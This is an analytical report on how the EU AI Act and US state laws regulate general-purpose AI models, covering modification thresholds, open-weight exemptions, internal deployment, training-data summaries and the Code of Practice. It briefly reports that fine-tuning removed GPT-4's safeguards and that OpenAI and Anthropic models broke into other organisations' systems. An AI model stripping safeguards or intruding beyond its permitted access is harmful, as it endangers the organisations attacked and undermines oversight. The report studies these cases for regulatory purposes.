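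A more serious weakness of the one-third test is that the compute used for a modification is a poor guide to its danger. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's safeguards and leave most of its abilities intact. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface to follow harmful instructions. The test would cover a company that used a lot of compute to teach a model Vietnamese law, but not one that used very little to remove the model's refusal to help with chemical weapons.

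Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the compute test with "consequence scanning", in which the firm considers whether its changes create new risks or make existing ones worse. They borrow an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A firm that used little compute could then become a provider if it made the model substantially more dangerous.

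They also propose "federated compliance", in which the two companies divide the work. The original provider would test the base model with standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the modifying firm would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. The original provider would also keep a copy of the base model. If the triage assistant told a patient with chest pain to stay at home, the parties could put the same question to the base model. If the base model answered well, the fault would probably lie in the firm's changes or its use of the model. A public database would record models and their modifications, and small firms would have simpler procedures.

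This division fits what each company knows, and the saved copy would make many disputes easier to settle. Consequence scanning is harder to apply consistently, because two careful firms could reach different conclusions about the same modification, and a careless one could decide it had changed nothing important. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring behaviour directly, by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions. A regulator could check those results, though somebody would still have to choose the questions and decide how large a difference matters.

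None of these tests will do much about a person who deliberately removes safeguards without telling anyone. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that rules will have to require original developers to reduce the risk from later modifications. They would add duties for firms that modify models only where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level and the duties would meaningfully reduce it.

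### The exemption for open-weight models

In the EU, the provider of an open-weight model may not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to downstream providers, or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. Lawmakers wanted to encourage research and innovation, and reasoned that anyone can already inspect an open model.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. According to the European Commission, a licence fails if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement for commercial use or for products with more than a certain number of users. A provider also loses the exemption if people can reach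 the model only through the provider's own website and have to pay or view advertisements there. The provider may ask to be credited, sell optional support, and forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

The exemption has two main limits. It never covers copyright policies or the public summary of training content, because people can learn little from the weights about where the data came from. It also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If both models in the calculation had open weights and suitable licences, the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model could use the exemption, but the provider of the 405-billion-parameter model could not.

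The argument about inspection is only partly convincing. A skilled laboratory can learn a lot by experimenting with the weights, but the triage firm cannot discover that the model handles chest pain badly by reading billions of numbers. The firm would get the published account of the model's limitations, but not the fuller documentation that a customer of a closed model should receive. If its product were high-risk, Article 25 would require a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information the firm needs. The article's exception for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. This requirement seems hard to meet for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

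Veale and Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, warn that the rules on open-source, non-commercial and fine-tuned models leave loopholes for companies that want to avoid regulation. The non-commercial loophole exists because the definition of supplying a model on the market requires a commercial activity. This sensibly exempts a university that shares its research, but a model that a non-profit gives away can end up in as many products as one that a company sells.

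### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts OpenAI's own finding that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. A company can therefore harm outsiders with a model it has never offered to anyone.

Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) why models used inside a company can be riskier than public ones. Companies often give their own researchers versions that comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot could do on the company's servers. Because companies use these models to design their successors, decisions outsiders cannot observe affect the products the public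 will later use.

European law is ambiguous about whether the duties cover models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

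The Commission's reading would cover a model that a company uses to decide which customers' accounts to close, but probably not one that a few researchers try out for a week. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next model is harder to classify, because the company could call this research while the Commission could call it essential to a product already on sale. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter.

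The Californian and New York statutes are clearer because they mention internal use explicitly. Some of their duties depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. Kwon and Casper also examined a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they could enforce it only after a company released a system externally.

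These uncertainties about scope are the first of three gaps that Kwon and Casper found. Another is about timing, because a company can change an internal model continuously, while public products tend to have distinct versions. The two state laws require quarterly summaries of internal risks but don't specify which changes call for an earlier update. The EU's Code of Practice lets providers decide whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

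Regulators still depend on the companies for information. Customers, journalists and independent researchers notice faults in public models, but they cannot see internal ones. New York requires large developers to register, so officials know that a company exists but not which models it runs. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither can independently verify the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

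Companies have reasonable objections to rules on internal models. Researchers train many experimental versions and discard most of them, so reporting each one would create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety. Reports could also expose details of unreleased models that are valuable to competitors and thieves. A narrower rule could exempt short experiments and apply once staff rely on a model for routine work or let it act on other computer systems. The law would then have to define how much use triggers the duty, perhaps by the number of staff using the model, how long they have used it or the permissions it has.

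### What compute thresholds miss

Training compute is easy to calculate and available early, and a regulator can compare the figure with the number of chips the company used. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

One imperfection comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train six smaller ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of the small model must count the compute used to generate private training examples, including discarded ones, but not the compute used to train the large model.

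Suppose a developer trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A 405-billion-parameter model generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15 per cent of the EU's higher threshold, but it leaves out the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model.

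The small model would probably still be weaker than its teacher. If developers had to count the teacher's compute, every start-up that trained a modest model with help from a leading one could end up in the strictest class. The Commission's exclusion of that compute is therefore defensible, provided the Commission uses its power to designate the occasional small model that is exceptionally capable.

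Compute thresholds can also miss improvements made after pre-training. The EU and California both count the compute that a provider spends on later training, so a company cannot avoid a threshold simply by moving work from pre-training to fine-tuning. But a small amount of compute at this stage can improve a model substantially. Williams and colleagues describe a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving finished models. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

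For the 70-billion-parameter model, a fivefold gain would be like raising its training compute from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 3.2 × 10^25, close to that of the much larger model, but its legal class would stay the same. The gain applies to the tasks that the benchmark measures, so it does not make the two models equal in general. Still, a regulator who looked only at training compute could badly misjudge a model's ability at a particular dangerous task. Some techniques, such as connecting a model to tools or letting it work for longer on each answer, involve no training, and the compute they use does not count towards the thresholds.

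A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As companies build larger data centres, more models cross 10^25, including some that are no longer among the most advanced. Better methods also allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new act of Parliament, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend that it review the figure regularly. They also propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, which would be easier to enforce than notification when a provider becomes reasonably certain that its model will cross the threshold.

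### Capability, users, revenue or a regulator's decision

The most direct alternative is to test a model's abilities. A benchmark study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one measure and comparing it with the result for a reference model chosen by the authority. This would cover a strong distilled model and exempt a weak model trained with a lot of compute. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, which is too late to supervise its training. Companies could also train models for the tests, and the authority would need harder tests once most models score near the maximum. General ability in mathematics is also an indirect measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

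The number of users indicates how widely a model's flaws could spread. A mediocre model with a bias against older patients could do more harm in 300 health products than a much more capable model in a single laboratory. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* suggests a way to measure reach. The EU already lists reach among its criteria for designation, and Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers can easily count customers who use their interface, but nobody knows how many people are running a copy of an open-weight model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* points out that a test based on reach would also cover more providers and require regulators to learn how to monitor harms such as bias and misinformation.

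A company's revenue is the easiest figure to check and shows roughly whether it can afford a compliance team, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in sales could train a model as powerful as any, yet it would avoid the heaviest duties in California and New York. A laboratory funded by a foreign government could avoid them too. Revenue is a better basis for deciding how much paperwork a company should do than for deciding whether anyone should test its model.

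Designation lets a regulator consider all of these facts together, and it is the only method that can deal with a model nobody anticipated, but it is slow and requires expertise. Companies will want to know in advance whether they are covered, and a regulator with few technical staff may hesitate to designate a model whose provider has a large legal team. The EU combines designation with a compute threshold, so most large providers have to notify the Commission without waiting for a decision, and the Commission can concentrate on the exceptions. That seems a better use of a compute threshold than the Korean and American approach, in which a model below the threshold stays outside the law even if tests later show it is among the most capable in the world.

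## What must providers disclose in the European Union, and have they done so?

Since August 2025, *Article 53* of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) has required a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document it for regulators, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026, and the largest companies were slow to comply.

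| Duty | Who receives the information | Main contents | When the provider must update it | What the provider may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training, data, compute, energy use and evaluation results | Whenever it goes out of date | Items the authorities do not need for their work |
| Information for downstream providers | Companies that plan to build on the model | Intended tasks, technical requirements, origins of the data, capabilities and limitations | Whenever it goes out of date | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
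| Copyright policy | Nobody, unless the authorities ask | How the provider obeys copyright law | No fixed interval | The whole policy, from the public |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Types and sources of training data | Every six months if training continues, or sooner after a major change | Individual works, the exact mixture of data and the names of licensors |

A provider whose open-weight model qualifies for the exemption has only the last two duties.

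### The file for regulators

*Annex XI*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the model's architecture and size, the main design choices and the reasons for them. It must also state where the training data came from, how it selected the data and checked for bias, and how much compute and energy the training used. The provider keeps this file and hands over parts of it only when the AI Office asks. A national authority that needs it, perhaps to check a high-risk product built on someone else's model, requests it through the AI Office.

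The transparency chapter of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) turns these requirements into a standard form. A provider that does not sign the chapter must show compliance in some other way. Signatories keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release.

The amount of detail in the form depends on who receives it. The AI Office sees the number of parameters and the training compute to two significant figures. National authorities see a range for the number of parameters and the compute to the nearest power of ten. Downstream providers see the same parameter range but nothing about compute.

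Article 53 requires the documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but Annex XI lists them only for models with systemic risk, and the form has no field for them. The provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete the whole form and still omit something the Article requires. Veale and Quintais warn more generally that the Code contains omissions and misstatements, some of which could put a company that relies on it in breach of the law.

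A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. Article 54 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the representative to check that the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of it for ten years, and answer the AI Office's questions. Officials can then deal with someone in the EU instead of pursuing a company abroad. If the representative has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The representative would lose a paying client by doing this, so it is hard to know how often it will happen.

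### What the triage firm would receive

Suppose the firm from the earlier sections sells its triage assistant in the EU. *Annex XII*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, lists what the model's provider must tell the firm. The firm would learn which tasks the provider intends the model for and which uses the terms forbid, including whether the provider has ruled out clinical decisions. It would learn the maximum input length, which determines whether a long medical history will fit. It would also receive the licence, the technical requirements for connecting the model to a product, and a description of how the provider cleaned the data.

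The description of the data's origins is less helpful. On the EU Code of Practice's form, the provider ticks categories such as web crawling, user data or private datasets. Only the authorities receive information about what the provider did about biases and the mix of subjects in the data. A downstream provider might find the data's languages in the public summary instead. The suggested lengths of all the form's written descriptions total about 3,000 words, of which a downstream provider receives roughly 1,100.

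Annex XII does not mention test results, known failures or advance warning of changes. The firm's best argument for getting them is Article 53's more general requirement that the information give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Under the Code, a signatory must also answer, normally within 14 days, a downstream provider's requests for further information it needs for this purpose. The firm could ask, for example, whether the model tends to miss chest pain when a patient mentions it late in a conversation.

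The provider might reply that it has never tested this, and Article 53 would not require it to. Or it might have the results but call them confidential, since the duty to inform downstream providers is subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Article does not specify whether disclosure or secrecy prevails when a model's limitation is also a trade secret. A firm that gets no useful answer can now complain through a reporting channel the AI Office has opened for downstream providers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission could also add test results to the disclosures required by Annex XII without new legislation, because Article 53 lets it amend the annex.

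The form also makes it hard for a firm that modifies a model to apply the one-third test, because it gives the firm neither the original training compute nor the number of training tokens. The firm might know that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters, and read in the public summary that the training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. Training then took at least 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so any modification that uses less than 10^24 FLOP is under a third. But if the training text came to 8 trillion tokens, the provider would tick the box for 1 billion to 10 trillion, and the firm could conclude almost nothing about the original compute.

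### The copyright policy

EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Model providers must have a policy for finding and obeying these opt-outs. Website owners often express them in a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may not copy.

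Companies that sign the Code's copyright chapter make more specific commitments. They promise not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, to avoid known piracy sites, and to obey robots.txt and other established machine-readable signals. They must also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. The Code encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it.

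Reservations offer limited protection because an owner must know the name of a company's crawler to block it, and blocking it does not affect pages the company has already copied. The company can also obtain the same pages from a dataset that someone else collected. The public summary therefore matters to rightsholders even if every provider has a good policy.

### The summary of training content

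Providers must base the public summary on the template in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The first part identifies the model and describes the training data in general terms, including the languages, the date of the latest material and the amounts of text, images, audio and video. Providers give each amount as one of three ranges. The longest part covers data sources, and the required detail varies greatly by type of source.

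| Source | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, with a link if there is one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
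| Web pages the provider collected | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The provider then explains how it respected reservations of rights and removed illegal content. It must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish, and may leave gaps if they can show that the information is lost or disproportionately hard to recover.

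The list of domain names is the most revealing requirement. A large company that collected pages from 2 million domains would have to name 200,000 of them. A small company with the same data would have to name only 1,000, because small companies must list 5 per cent of their domains or 1,000, whichever is lower.

Many authors probably could not use even the longer list to find out whether a provider had used their work. A novelist's small website would probably not be among the top 10 per cent, and the template does not require providers to list individual books. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular domain. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the novelist would still have to prove in court that the company had used the work and infringed her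 rights. The AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but does not check for particular works.

Rightsholders had asked for more. A report by CSPLA (2024), a council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright, argued that the summary should go beyond the main sources and that the AI Act did not rule out a list of protected works. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objected to the ranges and called for precise figures on dataset size and composition. The range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens supports this complaint, since its upper end is 10,000 times its lower end.

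Developers were reluctant to disclose their data, and Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes them as growing more reluctant as competition intensified. The Commission addressed their concerns about trade secrets by not requiring the exact mix of sources and asking for very little about licensed data. It rejected the list of works because Article 53 calls for a summary. That is a fair reading of the word, but one official purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, and it does little to help them when most cannot tell from it whether a company used their work.

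### The summaries that providers have published

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web, providers' legal pages, technical reports and model-sharing sites in January 2026, about five months after the duty to publish training-content summaries began. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though many major providers had released updated models by then. They found four summaries from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft.

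The researchers then graded all five documents with up to 242 questions, weighted by importance. Some questions measured transparency, such as whether an answer was clear and complete, and others measured usefulness, such as whether a reader could find and understand it. Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public initiative, scored 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33 per cent for transparency and 25 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft left out whole sections and answered one question about the data by stating that it obeys the law. The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had meant the document as the official summary.

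These grades measure how well each organisation completed the template, so a high grade does not necessarily mean that readers learned much. Bria AI, for example, scored 95 per cent for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires hardly any detail.

By 7 August 2026, a few days after enforcement began, many more companies had published public summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin group behind the earlier assessment, counted 39 summaries and estimated that 20 models still lacked one. The 38 summaries it graded mostly received a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

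No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which version, so a rightsholder could not look up the pages. Mistral did not name its crawlers, although website owners need those names to block them. Google covered whole families of models with a single document. Among Chinese providers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

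The estimate of 20 missing summaries is less certain than the faults in the published ones, because it depends on which models need their own summary. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the lab acknowledged might be lawful if Luna were Sol's base model.

On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* similarly reported that many developers had provided only cursory information about their training data or none, though some of them had promised to do better. It also reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies that had signed the Code of Practice and then released new models without a meaningful summary of their training data.

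### What smaller developers write about the Act

The leading companies account for a tiny share of all published models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) examined the much larger number on Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets and applications. They collected about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where developers describe their work, from repositories created up to 2 September 2026. They searched the cards for several versions of the Act's name, and two people read and classified every match. Many matches were false, some because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

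Only 1,394 cards actually mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, out of about 2 million, or roughly one in 2,000. Nearly all of these model cards made a brief statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners declared that they complied and others told users that compliance was up to them, but few explained what they had done.

One in 2,000 is not the rate at which developers comply, because many of these models are probably too small or too narrow for Article 53 to apply, and a developer can describe a model's training data without mentioning the Act. The researchers also excluded cards in other languages. Their findings are better evidence of the quality of the statements than of compliance. A firm choosing a model for a medical product learns nothing about the model's data or faults from an instruction to obey the law.

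### How open the leading companies are overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a broader range of public disclosure than the EU's duties do. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each indicator. The indicators are about topics such as training data, labour, compute, risks and how people use a model after its release.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
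|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies revealed least about their training data, their compute, and the use and effects of their models.

The fall of 18 points since 2024 is partly due to changes in the Index, which added new indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The Index also gives no credit for documents that a company shows only to the AI Office or its customers, so a company could meet two of its four duties under Article 53 without raising its score. Still, four months after those duties took effect, there was no sign that they had made the leading companies more open with the public.

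### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to keep some of this information secret. Two developers with similar chips and methods can produce models of different quality because one chose and cleaned its data better. A competitor who learned the exact recipe could use it without paying for the experiments behind it.

xAI has made a version of this argument in court against a Californian law that also requires summaries of training data. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, the company argues that the law makes it reveal trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution and compels speech in breach of the First. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

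The trade-secret argument is strongest for the mixture of data and the methods of filtering it, neither of which providers have to publish. It is weaker for much of what they have left out. A crawler normally gives its name to every website it visits, so the name is hardly secret. The version of Common Crawl that a company used reveals little about which pages it kept or how much weight it gave them. A list of 200,000 domain names is more sensitive, because it shows where a company thought it could find good data. But the Commission considered this when it limited the list to the top 10 per cent, and a company that disagrees can challenge the limit openly instead of leaving the field blank.

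Providers may have withheld some information because of the risk of lawsuits. Orr writes that copyright cases have given developers an incentive to be vague, and the Law Society of Ireland notes that a summary published for the EU might create legal exposure elsewhere. This could be expensive for a company, but the risk of a lawsuit does not make information a trade secret.

Secrecy can do more harm when a provider withholds information from its own customers. If a provider has found that its model handles emergencies badly, a firm using the model for triage needs to know, even if the finding might also be useful to a competitor. A confidentiality agreement would usually protect both sides. The firm could read the results and design its product around them, but it would be liable if it passed them on.

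Disclosure also creates security risks. Someone who knew exactly which sites a company collects could plant misleading text there before the next crawl, and someone who understood its filters could write text to get past them. The EU's rules partly address these risks. Providers do not have to publish the details of their filters, and officials who receive the technical file must keep it secure. Each provider holds its own file until the AI Office asks for it, so a thief cannot steal every company's documentation from one place. The domain list does help attackers somewhat, although anyone could guess many of the biggest sites on it.

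### Paperwork and its cost

Critics who think disclosure achieves little often compare it with food labels. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) develops the comparison and identifies three weaknesses. The required information may not serve the policy's goals, regulators may not enforce the duty, and readers and companies may not change their behavior. The first two had clearly appeared in the EU by August 2026. Orr adds that even a complete list of sources would not explain why a company chose them, which people would need to know to contest the choice. The Code's form includes a field for the reasons behind design choices, with a suggested length of 200 words, but only the authorities can see it.

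The duty to publish training summaries can work even though few patients will ever read them, because researchers, journalists and lawyers can read them and tell others what they find. Because all companies were supposed to answer the same questions, the AI Accountability Lab could report exactly which fields they had left empty. The Commission could also see which developers had published nothing and, according to Euractiv, contacted them. In December 2026, it was still unclear whether this would produce better summaries.

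The burden on small developers is a more serious objection in principle, since a university has no compliance department. Yet the best summaries in January came from small and open projects. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that if these projects could manage it, well-funded laboratories can too. This is a good reply to the large companies, but it is less conclusive about small developers, because the projects that published early were the most committed to openness, and a developer that already shares its datasets can complete the form more easily.

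Working out whether the rules apply to them may be the harder task for many small developers. In one model card that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found, the developer claimed that a model was not general-purpose because its training had used too little compute. The developer cited the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP as if it were a limit in the Act. The researchers propose that Hugging Face and similar sites offer templates and automatic checks so that developers do not have to interpret the law alone.

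## What does the European Union require of the most capable models, and how is it enforced?

*Article 55* of the AI Act covers the most capable models, those with systemic risk, which usually took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Besides documenting these models, providers must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. By October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers.

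### The four duties in Article 55

A provider must evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model.

The third duty is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. Finally, the provider must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so that nobody can steal or tamper with the weights.

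The Code of Practice lists the tests, defines an acceptable level of risk and gives a reporting deadline in days, none of which Article 55 does. Experts can revise the Code faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

### A framework for the company and a report for each model

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. A company that signs the Code writes two main documents.

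The safety framework explains how the company finds, measures and limits severe risks across all its models. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards.

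For cyberattacks, a company might set a low tier for models that can explain known software flaws and a high tier for models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. It would test a new model before release, allow a margin for abilities the tests could have missed, and compare the result with its tiers. If the risk was too high, it would have to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, matched the parts of such a framework to the Code's clauses. Its outline includes open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, plans for responding to incidents, and events that should prompt the company to reassess the framework.

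The model report applies the framework to one model. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, a signatory must send the report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market, with a description of the model and an account of how the signatory assessed and reduced its risks. The signatory can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. The Code requires the signatory to publish a summary only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

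The Code also calls for independent outside testers. A company doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while so few people can test these models, but it could become an excuse to avoid outside testing if companies offer testers little time or access.

The chapter is about catastrophes, and none of the four listed risks covers ordinary mistakes. A provider could therefore have an exemplary safety framework for a model that often overlooks chest pain. A small firm that builds a triage assistant on that model has to rely on the documents it receives under Article 53, which need not mention the fault.

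### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
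| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a company learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a cyberattack and resolves the incident on 20 April, its first report is due by 6 March, an update by 3 April and the final report by 19 June.

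According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that publishes a guide to the AI Act, the reports must cover the sequence of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's part in it, the root cause and what the company has done in response. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and give downstream firms and users a way to report them. With the triage assistant, for example, the clinic might know that a patient had died after bad advice when the model provider did not.

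Companies may hesitate to put a failure in writing. The Commission has tried to reassure them. Its reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. A company with no systemic-risk model may choose whether to sign the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its documentation and copyright duties.

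Meta is the best-known company that has refused to sign the Code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four must still obey the Act if they offer models in the EU. Under *Article 55*, a provider that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. The provider can, for example, compare its own measures with the Code's point by point and explain any gaps.

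Signing the Code mainly makes supervision more predictable. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) expects non-signatories to receive more requests and to have to answer in more detail. But a signature is weak evidence of safe conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their models broke into other organisations' systems.

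### Why the Commission enforces the duties on models

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on finished products, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. One model can be part of products in all 27 member states, and it would be wasteful for 27 authorities to investigate the same training run, even if each could hire qualified staff. Christoph adds that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the EU's data protection law, under which some national authorities have lacked resources or applied the rules inconsistently.

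The member states' record on the AI Act supports this choice. Only eight countries had told the Commission by March 2026 about the national contact points that each member state had to set up by August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

If a national authority were investigating the triage assistant as a high-risk product and could not get information about the model inside it, the AI Office would have to supply that information. The authority could also ask the Commission to use its own powers against the model provider.

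When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office supervises both. It would supervise ChatGPT, for example, while a national authority would supervise an assistant that another firm built on the same OpenAI model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents make this division harder to apply and could delay intervention. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and act on a third company's website, so officials may first have to work out which authority is responsible.

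The duties on models also became enforceable earlier than those on high-risk products. The AI Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the duties on models, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A large company will therefore have enforceable duties for its model at least 16 months before the small firm that uses it for triage has to meet the high-risk requirements, which is almost the opposite of the position in Vietnam.

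### From a question to a fine

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to check compliance. A company that does not comply with a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine.

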